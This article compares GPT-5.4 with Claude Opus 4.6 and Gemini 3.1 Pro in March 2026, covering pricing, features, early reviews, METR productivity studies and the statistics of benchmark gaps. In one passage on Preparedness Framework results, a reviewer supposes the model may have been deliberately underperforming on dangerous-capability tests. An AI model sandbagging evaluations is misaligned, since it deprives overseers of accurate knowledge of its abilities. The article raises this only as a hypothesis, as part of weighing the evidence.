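# How GPT-5.4 was received and how it compared with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro

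## What were the three models, and how did they stand in March 2026?

GPT-5.4 is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can answer questions, write documents and code, and operate other software. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released it on 5 March 2026. Its rivals Anthropic and Google had released new models the month before, Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February. Most people looking for a top model that March chose among these three, so reviewers of GPT-5.4 spent much of their time comparing it with the other two.

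All three companies offer access to their models in two ways. Ordinary users open an app (ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini), free or by subscription. Developers connect their own programs to the model through an application programming interface (API) and pay for what they use.

### How people use and pay for these models

Companies charge for API use by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Their price lists give dollars per million tokens, with a higher price for output (the text the model generates) than for input (the text sent to it). A price of "$5/$25" means $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The tokens a model generates while thinking also count. Google, for example, includes them in its output price.

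A model's context window is the maximum amount of text, measured in tokens, that it can process at once. A million tokens is enough for a large codebase or thousands of pages of contracts. When a conversation exceeds the window, the software has to drop or summarise the older parts, which loses details.

Users can also choose how much a model thinks before it answers by setting its reasoning effort. The levels are low, medium, high and max for Opus 4.6, and range from none to xhigh for GPT-5.4. High effort helps with hard problems but wastes time and money on easy ones. Anthropic advised users to lower Opus 4.6's effort from high, the default, to medium if it was overthinking a task.

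An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a terminal, a browser or a set of files. It needs software to supply the tools and manage the steps, and developers call this software a harness. OpenAI's harness for programming is Codex, and Anthropic's is Claude Code.

The choice of harness can greatly change a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), lists two scores for GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, on a test of work in a computer terminal. It scored 64.7% in a common harness and 77.3% in Codex, the latter reported by OpenAI. In the common harness, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 were only about three points apart.

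### The three models side by side

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
| Release | 5 February 2026 | 19 February 2026, as a preview | 5 March 2026 |
| Largest context window | 1 million tokens, at first in beta | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens, in the API and Codex only |
| API price per million tokens, input/output | $5/$25 | $2/$12 | $2.50/$15 |
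| Price at launch for prompts over 200,000 tokens | $10/$37.50 | $4/$18 | $2.50/$15 up to the standard window of 272,000 |
| Where most people met it | Claude app, Claude Code | Gemini app | ChatGPT, Codex |

Opus is Anthropic's line of large, expensive models. In its launch post, *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic promised that the model would plan more carefully, review its own code better and work independently for longer. It cost the same as the previous Opus. Anthropic also added "agent teams" to Claude Code, which let several agents work on parts of a job in parallel, and gave the API a feature that automatically summarises old material as a conversation nears the limit of the context window.

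Opus 4.6 was the first Opus model with a million-token window, and at launch Anthropic added a surcharge for using it. Anthropic removed the surcharge in mid-March, about a week after GPT-5.4 came out. From then on, a 900,000-token request cost the same per token as a 9,000-token one, according to Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*. The input charge for a 900,000-token prompt fell from $9 to $4.50.

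Gemini 3.1 Pro was the cheapest of the three. It accepts text, images, audio and video. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro preview* lists limits of 1,048,576 input tokens and 65,536 output tokens, and the output limit is half that of Opus 4.6. Google put the model into the Gemini app, the research tool NotebookLM and a programming environment named Antigravity. Google released it as a preview and said in the launch post, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, that it still wanted to make advances in areas such as "ambitious agentic workflows" before general release. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) noted on launch day, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, that it cost less than half as much as Opus 4.6 and had very similar benchmark scores.

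### The position before GPT-5.4

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been trading the top position for months, according to Abdullahi's eWeek article *Google Unveils Gemini 3.1 Pro, Touting a Leap in ‘Complex Problem-Solving’* (2026). *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reported that Opus 4.6 took first place on the Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. Two weeks later, Google introduced Gemini 3.1 Pro, which beat both Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on several tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google introduces Gemini 3.1 Pro model for advanced reasoning tasks* (2026).

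OpenAI had the weakest reputation of the three companies. Claude Code led among developers who worked with agents, and many users found GPT-5.2, OpenAI's general model at the time, stiff and argumentative. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro* (Constellation Research, 2026) summed up February by saying that Anthropic "increasingly steals LLM headlines", while OpenAI was "making ChatGPT updates".

Gemini 3.1 Pro was also weaker at office work, despite its strength in reasoning tests. Anthropic reported a wide lead for Opus 4.6 over GPT-5.2 on GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional tasks in fields such as finance and law. Google's own model card ranked those two in the same order and put Gemini 3.1 Pro well behind both. A new OpenAI model therefore had room to catch up with Opus 4.6 on this kind of work.

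### What OpenAI changed

Until March, Codex users had to choose between GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's best programming model, and GPT-5.2, its general model. GPT-5.4 combined the two. OpenAI said in its announcement that the jump in the version number reflected this, and that having one model would simplify the choice in Codex.

The merger did little to improve coding. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5.4 scored about one point higher than GPT-5.3-Codex on one coding benchmark and about two points lower on another. But users could now get programming of that standard from the same model they used to write reports or search the web. OpenAI had also focused on improving the model's work with spreadsheets, presentations and documents, and it released a ChatGPT add-in for Excel on the same day.

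GPT-5.4 was also OpenAI's first general-purpose model with native computer use, meaning it can operate a computer through the screen as a person does. The model receives a screenshot and responds with keystrokes or a mouse click at a given point. It can also control a browser by writing code. Developers can set when it must ask for confirmation before acting. Blurred images can cause clicks to miss small buttons, so OpenAI raised the limit on image detail to about 10 million pixels and reported more accurate clicking in early tests.

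GPT-5.4's million-token context window was available in the API and, as an experiment, in Codex. The standard window in Codex was 272,000 tokens, and any larger request counted double against a user's limits. ChatGPT kept the same window it had for GPT-5.2 Thinking. In OpenAI's tests of finding details buried in long texts, the model's accuracy dropped steeply beyond about 256,000 tokens.

In ChatGPT, GPT-5.4 starts its response to a long or complex request by outlining its plan, and the user can add instructions or change its direction while it works. Previously, a user who saw an answer going wrong had to start again or correct it in later turns. The feature came first to the website and the Android app.

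OpenAI also claimed that individual statements by GPT-5.4 were 33% less likely to be false than those by GPT-5.2, on a set of prompts where users had earlier flagged factual errors. Because the prompts were selected for those errors, the figure does not show how often GPT-5.4 makes errors in everyday use.

With GPT-5.4, the input price rose 43%, from $1.75 to $2.50 per million tokens, and the output price rose from $14 to $15. OpenAI argued that the model needed fewer tokens for the same work, which would offset some of the increase.

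### Tool search

Tool search, the most technical of the changes, addresses the problem of prompts getting longer as agents get more tools. To use a tool, a model needs a definition of what the tool does, what information it requires and in what form. Developers used to put every definition into the prompt at the start. With many tools, this added thousands or tens of thousands of tokens to each request, most of them about tools the model never used.

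With tool search, the model starts with a short list of the available tools and a way to search it. When it needs a tool, it looks up the full definition, which the system adds to the end of the conversation. This saves space, and it also saves money because the earlier text stays unchanged and can qualify for OpenAI's "cached" price. That price, $0.25 per million tokens for GPT-5.4, is a tenth of the normal input price and applies to unchanged text that OpenAI's servers have recently processed and stored.

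OpenAI tested the method on 250 tasks from MCP Atlas, a benchmark by the company Scale. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to outside services, and each service runs as a "server" that offers a group of tools. OpenAI connected 36 servers and ran the tasks twice, once with every tool definition in the prompt and once with all the servers behind tool search. Accuracy was the same, but tool search reduced total token use by 47%.

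The 47% reduction applies to this one set-up. As VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 with native computer use mode* pointed out at the time, it does not mean that GPT-5.4 used 47% fewer tokens in general. This set-up had 36 servers, which is a lot, and an agent with only a handful of tools has fewer definitions to leave out. The saving in dollars may also have been smaller than the saving in tokens, because definitions that sit unchanged at the start of every request are the kind of text that gets the cached price. OpenAI published the token count but no figure for cost.

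### GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in two versions. The standard model is called GPT-5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT and GPT-5.4 in the API. It replaced GPT-5.2 Thinking for Plus, Team and Pro subscribers.

GPT-5.4 Pro is for people who want the best possible result on a difficult problem and can afford it. In ChatGPT it came only with the Pro and Enterprise plans, and in the API it cost $30/$180, twelve times as much as the standard model. In OpenAI's tests, Pro was clearly ahead of the standard model on advanced mathematics and hard web research, but slightly behind it on professional office tasks. The standard model is the natural counterpart of Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, since GPT-5.4 Pro cost six times as much as Opus for input and fifteen times as much as Gemini.

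### What has replaced them

None of the three models stayed at the top for long, and their scores are now of historical interest. OpenAI scheduled GPT-5.6 Terra to replace GPT-5.4 in the Codex menu for ChatGPT subscribers on 31 August 2026, though Vaughan (2026) noted in *GPT-5.4 Retires on 31 August* that API access would continue. Opus 4.6 was still on sale as a legacy model in November, according to Dubach (2026) in *Claude Opus 4.6*, and Anthropic has promised not to retire it before 5 February 2027.

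As of December 2026, OpenAI's leading models are GPT-6.2 Astra, for the hardest projects, and GPT-6.2 Sol, for everyday work, both released on 17 November (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*). Anthropic's strongest general model is Claude Fable 5.2, launched on 9 November (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Its Opus line has reached Opus 5.5, released in September. Google has moved on to the Gemini 4 series, and the fourth model in the series, Neon, came out on 18 November (Constantin, 2026, *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*).

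## What did the first reviewers and users conclude?

Most early reviewers thought that GPT-5.4 had caught up with Claude Opus 4.6, and some thought it was better. But some experienced users noticed hardly any improvement, and one well-known AI newsletter still treated Gemini 3.1 Pro as the leading model. Nearly all of these people chose their own tasks and knew which model they were using, so their reports are better evidence of how GPT-5.4 felt to use than of how it ranked.

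### Mowshowitz's verdict

The fullest collection of early reactions is Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade* (2026). Mowshowitz writes a newsletter on AI, and his reviews of new models combine his own opinion with quotations from dozens of users. Before March he thought Opus 4.6 was better than OpenAI's models for all but a few narrow uses. He changed his mind after GPT-5.4, which he judged a substantial upgrade on both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and wrote that it "puts OpenAI back in the game".

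He found the model excellent at assembling facts and working out what was going on. It also pushed back hard on him, sometimes when he thought it was wrong, but he preferred this to a model that gives in without being convinced. He noticed little personality in it, though, and enjoyed Opus 4.6 more. He had not written any code since the release, so his view that GPT-5.4 was "clearly good at coding" was based on what others told him.

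Mowshowitz did not think GPT-5.4 was a large advance in core capability. His main evidence was its results under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which tests models for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks. GPT-5.4 crossed no new threshold, and its scores were close to those of GPT-5.3-Codex, with tiny gains on some tests and losses on others. The one large rise was on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competition problems, from 12.2% to 23%. OpenAI had published no GPT-5.3-Codex score for that test, so Mowshowitz assumed that model already had most of the gain.

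Mowshowitz offered three possible explanations for why people found GPT-5.4 so much more useful. OpenAI might have tuned it to the company's own metrics and the most common tasks, in which case the gains would not carry over to unusual, difficult work. The model might have been deliberately doing badly on the tests, which he called terrifying if OpenAI had failed to notice. Or GPT-5.4 might basically be GPT-5.3-Codex turned into a general chat model.

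That last explanation best fits OpenAI's account of merging its two lines of models. It also accounts for some of the disagreement among users, because people who came from GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT got the improvements of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 all at once, while programmers who already worked in Codex had most of them before the release.

Mowshowitz advised readers to ask both GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all their questions for a while and form their own opinion. He asked both when he needed more than a quick answer, which he had not found worthwhile with GPT-5.2. He rarely bothered with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is weak evidence about its quality because he had few chances to discover what it does well.

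Others also settled on using two models. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, used Claude when he wanted an opinion and GPT-5.4 for long, very specific to-do lists. The AI Daily Brief headed its round-up of reactions "OpenAI Is Back" and reported that a diehard Claude Code user at the media company Every now used GPT-5.4 daily. Daniel Losey, a programmer whom Mowshowitz quotes, had got almost no working code from GPT-5.4 but kept it around because, when Claude got stuck in a loop, GPT-5.4 would break the code in a new way that Claude could fix.

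### How Mowshowitz weighs contradictory reports

Mowshowitz believes benchmarks are no longer useful for ranking the top models. His alternative is to use the models, collect other users' reports, and form what he calls a gestalt, an overall impression from many pieces of evidence. He expects the reports to contradict each other and thinks working through the contradictions is unavoidable.

He gathers public posts and replies from his followers, sorts them into groups, and prints them with short remarks of his own. The GPT-5.4 review has separate groups for enthusiasts, people who saw a modest upgrade, programmers in Codex, people who care about personality, and people who were unimpressed. Readers can go straight to comments from people whose work resembles theirs.

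He weighs the comments without scoring them. He quoted the reviewer Matt Shumer in full because Shumer had been good at calibrating his hype in the past. He also pays attention to how many people complain, since every model is bad at something, every release disappoints somebody, and a few complaints mean little.

Complaint counts can mislead because people who love or hate a new model are more likely to post about it than people who find it fine. This matters less when Mowshowitz compares one release with the last, because he gathers reactions from much the same audience each time. If that audience received GPT-5.4 more warmly than GPT-5.2, the model probably improved for them, whatever their biases. His method is weaker for comparing GPT-5.4 with Opus 4.6, because the audience's fondness for one company directly affects the result.

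Some early users contradicted each other partly because they were doing different things. Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician and vice-dean at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poland, was deeply impressed when a model solved a problem he had curated for about 20 years, and he called the solution clean and almost human. Another user, Acer, thought GPT-5.4 Pro was worse at mathematics than GPT-5.2 Pro because it was more careless, though also more creative. A third, who used the standard version, found it better at getting the right answer but no better at understanding or proving things. All three can be right, since a careless but inventive model may solve a problem that others have failed to solve and still make mistakes in routine proofs.

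### Shumer's "best model in the world"

Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur, gave the most enthusiastic of the prominent reviews. After testing GPT-5.4 for a week before its release, he called it "the best model in the world, by far" and described coding in Codex as essentially solved. He was most surprised that he had almost stopped using OpenAI's expensive Pro models, which he had relied on for nearly everything. The standard version with heavy thinking was good enough, and he found even GPT-5.4's standard mode better than earlier models in Pro mode. He also waited less, because the model reached the same results with fewer reasoning tokens.

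He had three complaints:

- Its taste in front-end design, the part of a website or app that users see, was far behind that of both Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.
- It could miss obvious facts about the real world. A travel itinerary looked perfect until he noticed that the model had chosen places that would be mobbed by students on spring break. He had to start again with a fuller prompt.
- In OpenClaw, a harness for running personal agents, it kept stopping before it had finished the task.

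Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company would be able to fix all three.

The complaints are more useful to a reader than the headline because each describes a specific failure that others can look for. Other users did report the first one. Simon Smith praised the model except on design tasks, and another user who liked its coding still preferred Claude for the front end. Shumer also wrote that once OpenAI fixed the design problem, he would have no reason to use any other model. He therefore still had a reason to use another model in March, and a web designer who read only "by far" would have been misled.

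Shumer's third complaint, that GPT-5.4 stopped before finishing tasks, conflicts with the account of Eleanor Berger, who considered it the best model for agents and said it completed long, complex tasks. The harness may explain the difference, since Shumer saw the early stops in OpenClaw but found the same model "insanely reliable" in Codex. Reports about whether GPT-5.4 finishes its tasks therefore reflect the harness as well as the model.

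### The Batch on Gemini 3.1 Pro

The Batch, the newsletter of Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, gave Google much more credit than Mowshowitz did. In February, *Gemini Seizes the Lead, Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* (2026) put Gemini 3.1 Pro ahead of its competitors and said its price was lower for the performance. *GPT-5.4’s Higher Performance, Higher Price* (2026) later said that GPT-5.4 had overtaken Claude "for the moment" and now challenged Gemini for the top spot.

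The argument rested on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis runs. GPT-5.4 scored 57, Gemini 3.1 Pro 57.2 and Opus 4.6 53. Running the index's ten benchmarks cost $2,950 for GPT-5.4, about 3.3 times the $892 for Gemini. Gemini could also process audio and video. The Batch said this combination made Google's model "a formidable obstacle" for any company that wanted to be the undisputed leader. It still considered GPT-5.4 a strong choice for coding and thought Codex had leapt ahead with it. It also suggested that GPT-5.4's price might be a bargain compared with paying people to do the same office work.

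The article attributes the 57 points to GPT-5.4 Pro, almost certainly by mistake. Mowshowitz gives a cost of $2,951 for the standard GPT-5.4 on the same tests, and Pro cost far more per token. The article also credits Pro with a 75% success rate on a computer-use test, a result OpenAI reported for the standard GPT-5.4. The comparison with Gemini still holds, but the article's description of GPT-5.4 as priced at the top of the market applies only to Pro, since the standard model cost less per token than Opus 4.6.

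The two reviews differed on Gemini because they used different evidence. The Batch compared scores and prices, and Gemini did very well on both. Mowshowitz gave little weight to scores and listened to users, most of whom compared GPT-5.4 with Claude. Those who mentioned Gemini often did so for a particular strength, such as images, where one user still ranked it ahead of GPT-5.4. Someone who needed to process large amounts of material cheaply had good reason to side with The Batch, but cost per benchmark mattered less to someone choosing an assistant to talk to all day.

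### Users who saw little change

A minority of the users in Mowshowitz's collection saw little or no improvement. One tried GPT-5.4 on a problem he had been working on with GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6, and got stuck at the same point. He still gave the model eight out of ten because it seemed as good in Codex as the specialised GPT-5.3-Codex. Another saw no overall improvement even over GPT-5.1, only a different mix of strengths and weaknesses. A third complained of repeated dead ends and thought Opus 4.6 at least made progress.

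Rasmus Fonnesbæk found that GPT-5.4 was slower than Anthropic's models at making spreadsheets and presentations, produced worse ones and often ran on until it crashed. He also disliked its writing. He used it only because he kept reaching his usage limits on Claude and because GPT-5.4's search was better and deeper. Nabeel Qureshi said that GPT-5.4 perfectly analysed a spreadsheet with 12 tabs. The two reports do not really conflict, since analysing a spreadsheet is a different task from making one.

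Several critics suspected that OpenAI had trained the model to score well rather than to be useful, and Mowshowitz partly agreed. He thought the company treated high scores on its own internal tests as success in themselves and concentrated on certain target uses, though he did not accuse it of chasing public benchmarks to boast about them. If he was right, people with common tasks would like the model much more than people with unusual ones. The reactions roughly fit that pattern, but they would look much the same if users simply had different standards, and nobody outside OpenAI could check the internal tests.

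### The follower poll

Mowshowitz also asked his followers which models they used and whether they were switching. Of those who now chose GPT for coding, 40% said they had switched because of GPT-5.4. He called this a very good result, and a surprising one because these people could already have used GPT-5.3-Codex. Fewer had switched for other work, though almost everyone agreed that GPT-5.4 was clearly better at it than GPT-5.2.

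The 40% is a share of GPT users, not of all respondents. If 30 of 100 respondents chose GPT for coding, 12 would have switched because of the new model and 18 would already have been using GPT. The figure doesn't measure what share of programmers preferred GPT-5.4 to Opus 4.6.

Mowshowitz warned that his followers were probably biased towards Anthropic. That bias can inflate the 40%, even though winning over a sceptical audience might seem to make OpenAI's result more impressive. An audience with many Claude users has many people who could switch to GPT and few who already used it, so a modest number of newcomers makes up a much larger share of its GPT users than it would in an audience full of long-standing OpenAI customers.

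The poll also measured only movement toward GPT. Mowshowitz assumed that hardly anyone had left GPT, or that those who had did so for reasons unrelated to the new model. Politics was at least one such reason that week, as Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon and developers brought up defence contracts when discussing which company's coding tools to use. The 40% would not include followers who left OpenAI on principle. Some who left Anthropic for political reasons might also have said they switched because of GPT-5.4.

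Usage limits were another reason to switch to GPT-5.4. Knud Berthelsen liked its more generous allowance, and Petr Baudis liked that work in Codex did not use up his weekly Claude quota. Joe Devon still slightly preferred Opus in Claude Code, but he was making GPT-5.4 his main model so that he could move to a cheaper Claude plan. A poll would count him as a switcher despite that preference.

The poll shows that GPT-5.4 was good enough for a noticeable number of interested, well-informed people to change their habits within days. Many of them could have used OpenAI's best coding model before but hadn't bothered. The poll cannot show whether they kept using GPT-5.4, or whether the average ChatGPT user noticed a difference.

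### How reliable were the reports?

Some of the early praise came from people with a stake in the model. The reactions Mowshowitz quotes include posts by OpenAI employees, whom he labels as such. The testimonials on OpenAI's launch page came from its customers. Customers can be good judges because they try a model on work that matters to them, but OpenAI chose which testimonials to publish.

Early access is a subtler problem. OpenAI let some outsiders use GPT-5.4 before the release, including Shumer and the research group Epoch AI, which tested it on difficult mathematics. A reviewer who hopes to be invited again has a reason to be kind, though Shumer still published his complaints. The more practical concern is that early testers used the model before it had many users. Shumer praised its speed only on the condition that it held up as more people joined. After the release, the journalist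 Kelsey Piper was "super impressed" with GPT-5.4 on medium-sized research projects, but found that its Heavy Thinking mode sometimes timed out, tried the same thing again and timed out again.

Few people compared the models blind, without knowing which had written each answer. Expectations colour judgement, and many of these users had strong loyalties. One described himself as "Claude-pilled" while praising GPT-5.4. Blind testing would also have been difficult in long conversations. Users complained that GPT-5.4 kept ending its answers with offers to reveal something "most people miss", and anyone familiar with this pattern could have identified the model.

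Baudis came closer than most to a controlled comparison. He divided ordinary software engineering work equally between GPT-5.4 and Claude for several days, and sometimes gave both the same task at once. He found that GPT-5.4 took longer to get things done, but that may not hold at equal settings, because he ran GPT-5.4 on xhigh effort and Opus on medium.

The policy writer Dean Ball tried GPT-5.4 on a task he had assumed Claude would win, and said its answer "leapt off the screen". His report also carries more weight because the result went against his expectation. But his example concerned voice and style, and he could not share the details publicly, so nobody else could judge the answer.

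Fans and critics of GPT-5.4 agreed that it was good at search, and such agreement is probably the best evidence in the collection. Berthelsen, who liked GPT-5.4, said it was much better than Opus 4.6 at search. Fonnesbæk, who found its writing infuriating, named search as one of the two reasons he used it at all. A programmer who used it in Codex was surprised when it began to check her class notes on systems programming against the Linux manual, page by page, without being told to look there. Loyalty to OpenAI doesn't easily explain this pattern, or the one in front-end design, where people who otherwise loved GPT-5.4 preferred its rivals.

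### What METR learned about judging AI by feel

There is experimental evidence that even skilled users can misjudge how much an AI tool helps them. In the first half of 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, mostly bug fixes and new features, which took about two hours on average. For each task, the equivalent of a coin flip decided whether they could use AI.

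Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed that it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger reductions, of 39% and 38%.

The slowdown result is now dated. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, both at least a year older than GPT-5.4, and worked on code they knew extremely well. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that their results did not mean AI was useless elsewhere or that later models would fail to speed up the same people. But the programmers' misjudgment of how AI affected their speed still matters for the reviews of GPT-5.4. They were experienced professionals who had just done the work, and their estimates were off by about 39 percentage points.

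The trial compared working with AI to working without it, so it did not measure how well people can compare one model with another. Comparing models may be easier, since a user can give both the same job and look at the results side by side, as Baudis did. But the reviewers who praised GPT-5.4 for making them faster were making the kind of estimate that the programmers got wrong, and few of them timed their work.

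METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools from August 2025, but many programmers no longer wanted to take part if it meant doing half of their work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task took.

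The follow-up had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI now cut the time needed by an estimated 18% for the ten original participants who returned, and by an estimated 4% for the new recruits. Both margins of error were wide enough to include no effect. METR considered the data unreliable and thought the true benefit was probably larger, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were missing. It also thought AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

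Between February and April 2026, when all three models were newly released or about to be, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their own productivity. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed can increase more than value because AI also speeds up tasks that are worth little. For example, a researcher might take an hour to build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days, but the dashboard may barely improve the project.

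METR had doubts about these answers too. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. In the two cases where it could see public results of the work, it was confident that the person had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code, so the survey shares some of the weaknesses of Mowshowitz's poll.

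Later evidence points more clearly to real gains. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week METR investigation at Anthropic that ended in October. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed most of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

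The early reviewers of GPT-5.4, writing in March, chose their own models and tasks and decided for themselves how to judge the results. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published at the end of November, instead randomly assigned participants to Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a later Anthropic model. All participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster, and the script's running time determined the result. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

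## Can benchmarks show which of the three was best?

General benchmarks could not show whether GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro was best overall in March 2026. The models' scores were so close that the order changed from one testing company to the next. Some narrower tests separated the three clearly, but the winner depended on the subject. For example, GPT-5.4 was far ahead at writing mathematical proofs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong guesses.

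### What Mowshowitz argued

Mowshowitz opened his review by writing, "Benchmarks have never been less useful for telling us which models are best." He thought they still gave a good general sense of the landscape, and he went through about a dozen of them in the review, but he objected to using them to choose between models as close as these three. For that choice, he saw no substitute for using the models and gathering reports.

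Benchmark scores can still show clear differences between models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150, and GPT-5.4 scores 156. These scores are enough, without collected opinions, to show that GPT-5.4 was better than GPT-4o. GLM-5, a Chinese model released in the same month as Opus 4.6, is about nine points behind Opus.

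But the same index puts GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro within 1.2 points of each other. Epoch's range of plausible values for each model is about ten points wide, and the three ranges almost coincide, so a one-point lead is no reason to choose GPT-5.4. The overlap does not prove that the models were equal, because some of the uncertainty probably moves all the scores up or down together.

### Rankings that disagreed

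GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also virtually tied on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.4 Pro* lists no index score for the Pro version, which is further evidence that the score of 57 came from the standard model at xhigh effort.

Other rankings that Mowshowitz collected contradicted each other:

- Mercor, which tests models on professional services such as finance and law, had GPT-5.4 in first place.
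- Vals, another testing company, had it below Gemini 3.1 Pro and even below Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's cheaper mid-size model.
- On a test of programming in Haskell, GPT-5.4 set a record of 94.6%, against 92% for Gemini and 90.2% for Opus.
- On MageBench, where models play the card game Magic: The Gathering against each other, Opus had the highest rating and GPT-5.4 was seventh. GPT-5.4 played at medium effort.

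Any of the three companies could have found a chart to put in an advertisement.

The table gives the main general, mathematics and knowledge scores. The companies published the scores for Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI-2.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Questions | Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (March 2026) | Average of ten benchmarks | Many | 53 | 57.2 | 57 |
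| Epoch Capabilities Index | Combination of many benchmarks | Many | 155.6 | 155.1 | 156.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert academic questions | About 2,500 | 53.0% | 51.4% | 52.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 198 | 91.3% | 94.3% | 92.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Finding the rule behind visual puzzles | 120 | 68.8% | 77.1% | 73.3% |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge, minus wrong answers | About 6,000 | +14 | +33 | +10 |
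| US Mathematical Olympiad 2026 | Written proofs | 6 | 47% | 74.4% | 95.2% |

### How much is one point worth?

On Humanity's Last Exam, Opus 4.6 came first, GPT-5.4 second and Gemini 3.1 Pro third, with 1.6 percentage points between first and last. A simple calculation shows that this order means little.

An exam is a sample of all the questions its makers could have written. With a different set of equally hard questions, each model would have scored a little higher or lower. The standard error measures the typical size of this change. For a model that answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, it is

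√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.52 and *n* = 2,500, the result is 0.01, or one percentage point. So each of the three scores could easily have been a point higher or lower by chance with a different set of questions.

Chance affects both scores when two models are compared. If each score has a standard error of 1 point and the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points. Researchers usually want a gap of about twice the standard error before they attribute it to more than chance, which here would be 2.8 points, and the largest gap was 1.6 points.

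Assuming the scores are independent overstates the uncertainty in the gap, because all three models answered the same questions, and an unusually hard set would have lowered all three scores together. A fairer calculation uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If these make up a share *d* of the exam, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(*d*/*n*). At 20% of the exam, the standard error falls to 0.9 points, and the 1.6-point gap between Opus and Gemini is still slightly too small to pass the usual significance test. It would pass only if such questions made up less than about one-sixth of the exam.

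The companies ran the exam differently, and no formula accounts for those differences. Each company used its own search tool and its own method of stopping the model from finding the answers online. Those choices could easily change a score by a point.

Scores on smaller benchmarks have larger errors. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 tasks, so the standard error of each score is about four points. Gemini scored eight points higher than Opus, with GPT-5.4 halfway between them. If the errors were independent, the gap between Gemini and Opus would be only about one and a half times its own standard error. Gemini was probably better at these puzzles, but its eight-point lead is not strong evidence of that.

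### Tests that did separate the models

The strongest evidence against Mowshowitz comes from the 2026 US Mathematical Olympiad. Contestants have nine hours to write proofs for six problems. MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich, gave the same problems to AI models shortly after the contest ended on 22 March. According to Enterprise DNA (2026), GPT-5.4 at xhigh effort scored 95.24%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.4% and Opus 4.6 47%. The best models had scored close to zero on the same contest a year earlier.

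Each model attempted each of the six problems four times, and each attempt could earn up to seven points, for a maximum of 168. The percentages correspond to 160 points for GPT-5.4, 125 for Gemini and 79 for Opus.

All three models were already on sale when the contest took place, so none could have seen the problems in training. The MathArena project tests models on new competitions as they appear because a fixed set of questions may end up in training data (*MathArena*, 2025). Three AI models from different developers graded the proofs together, because a model tends to score its own work too highly.

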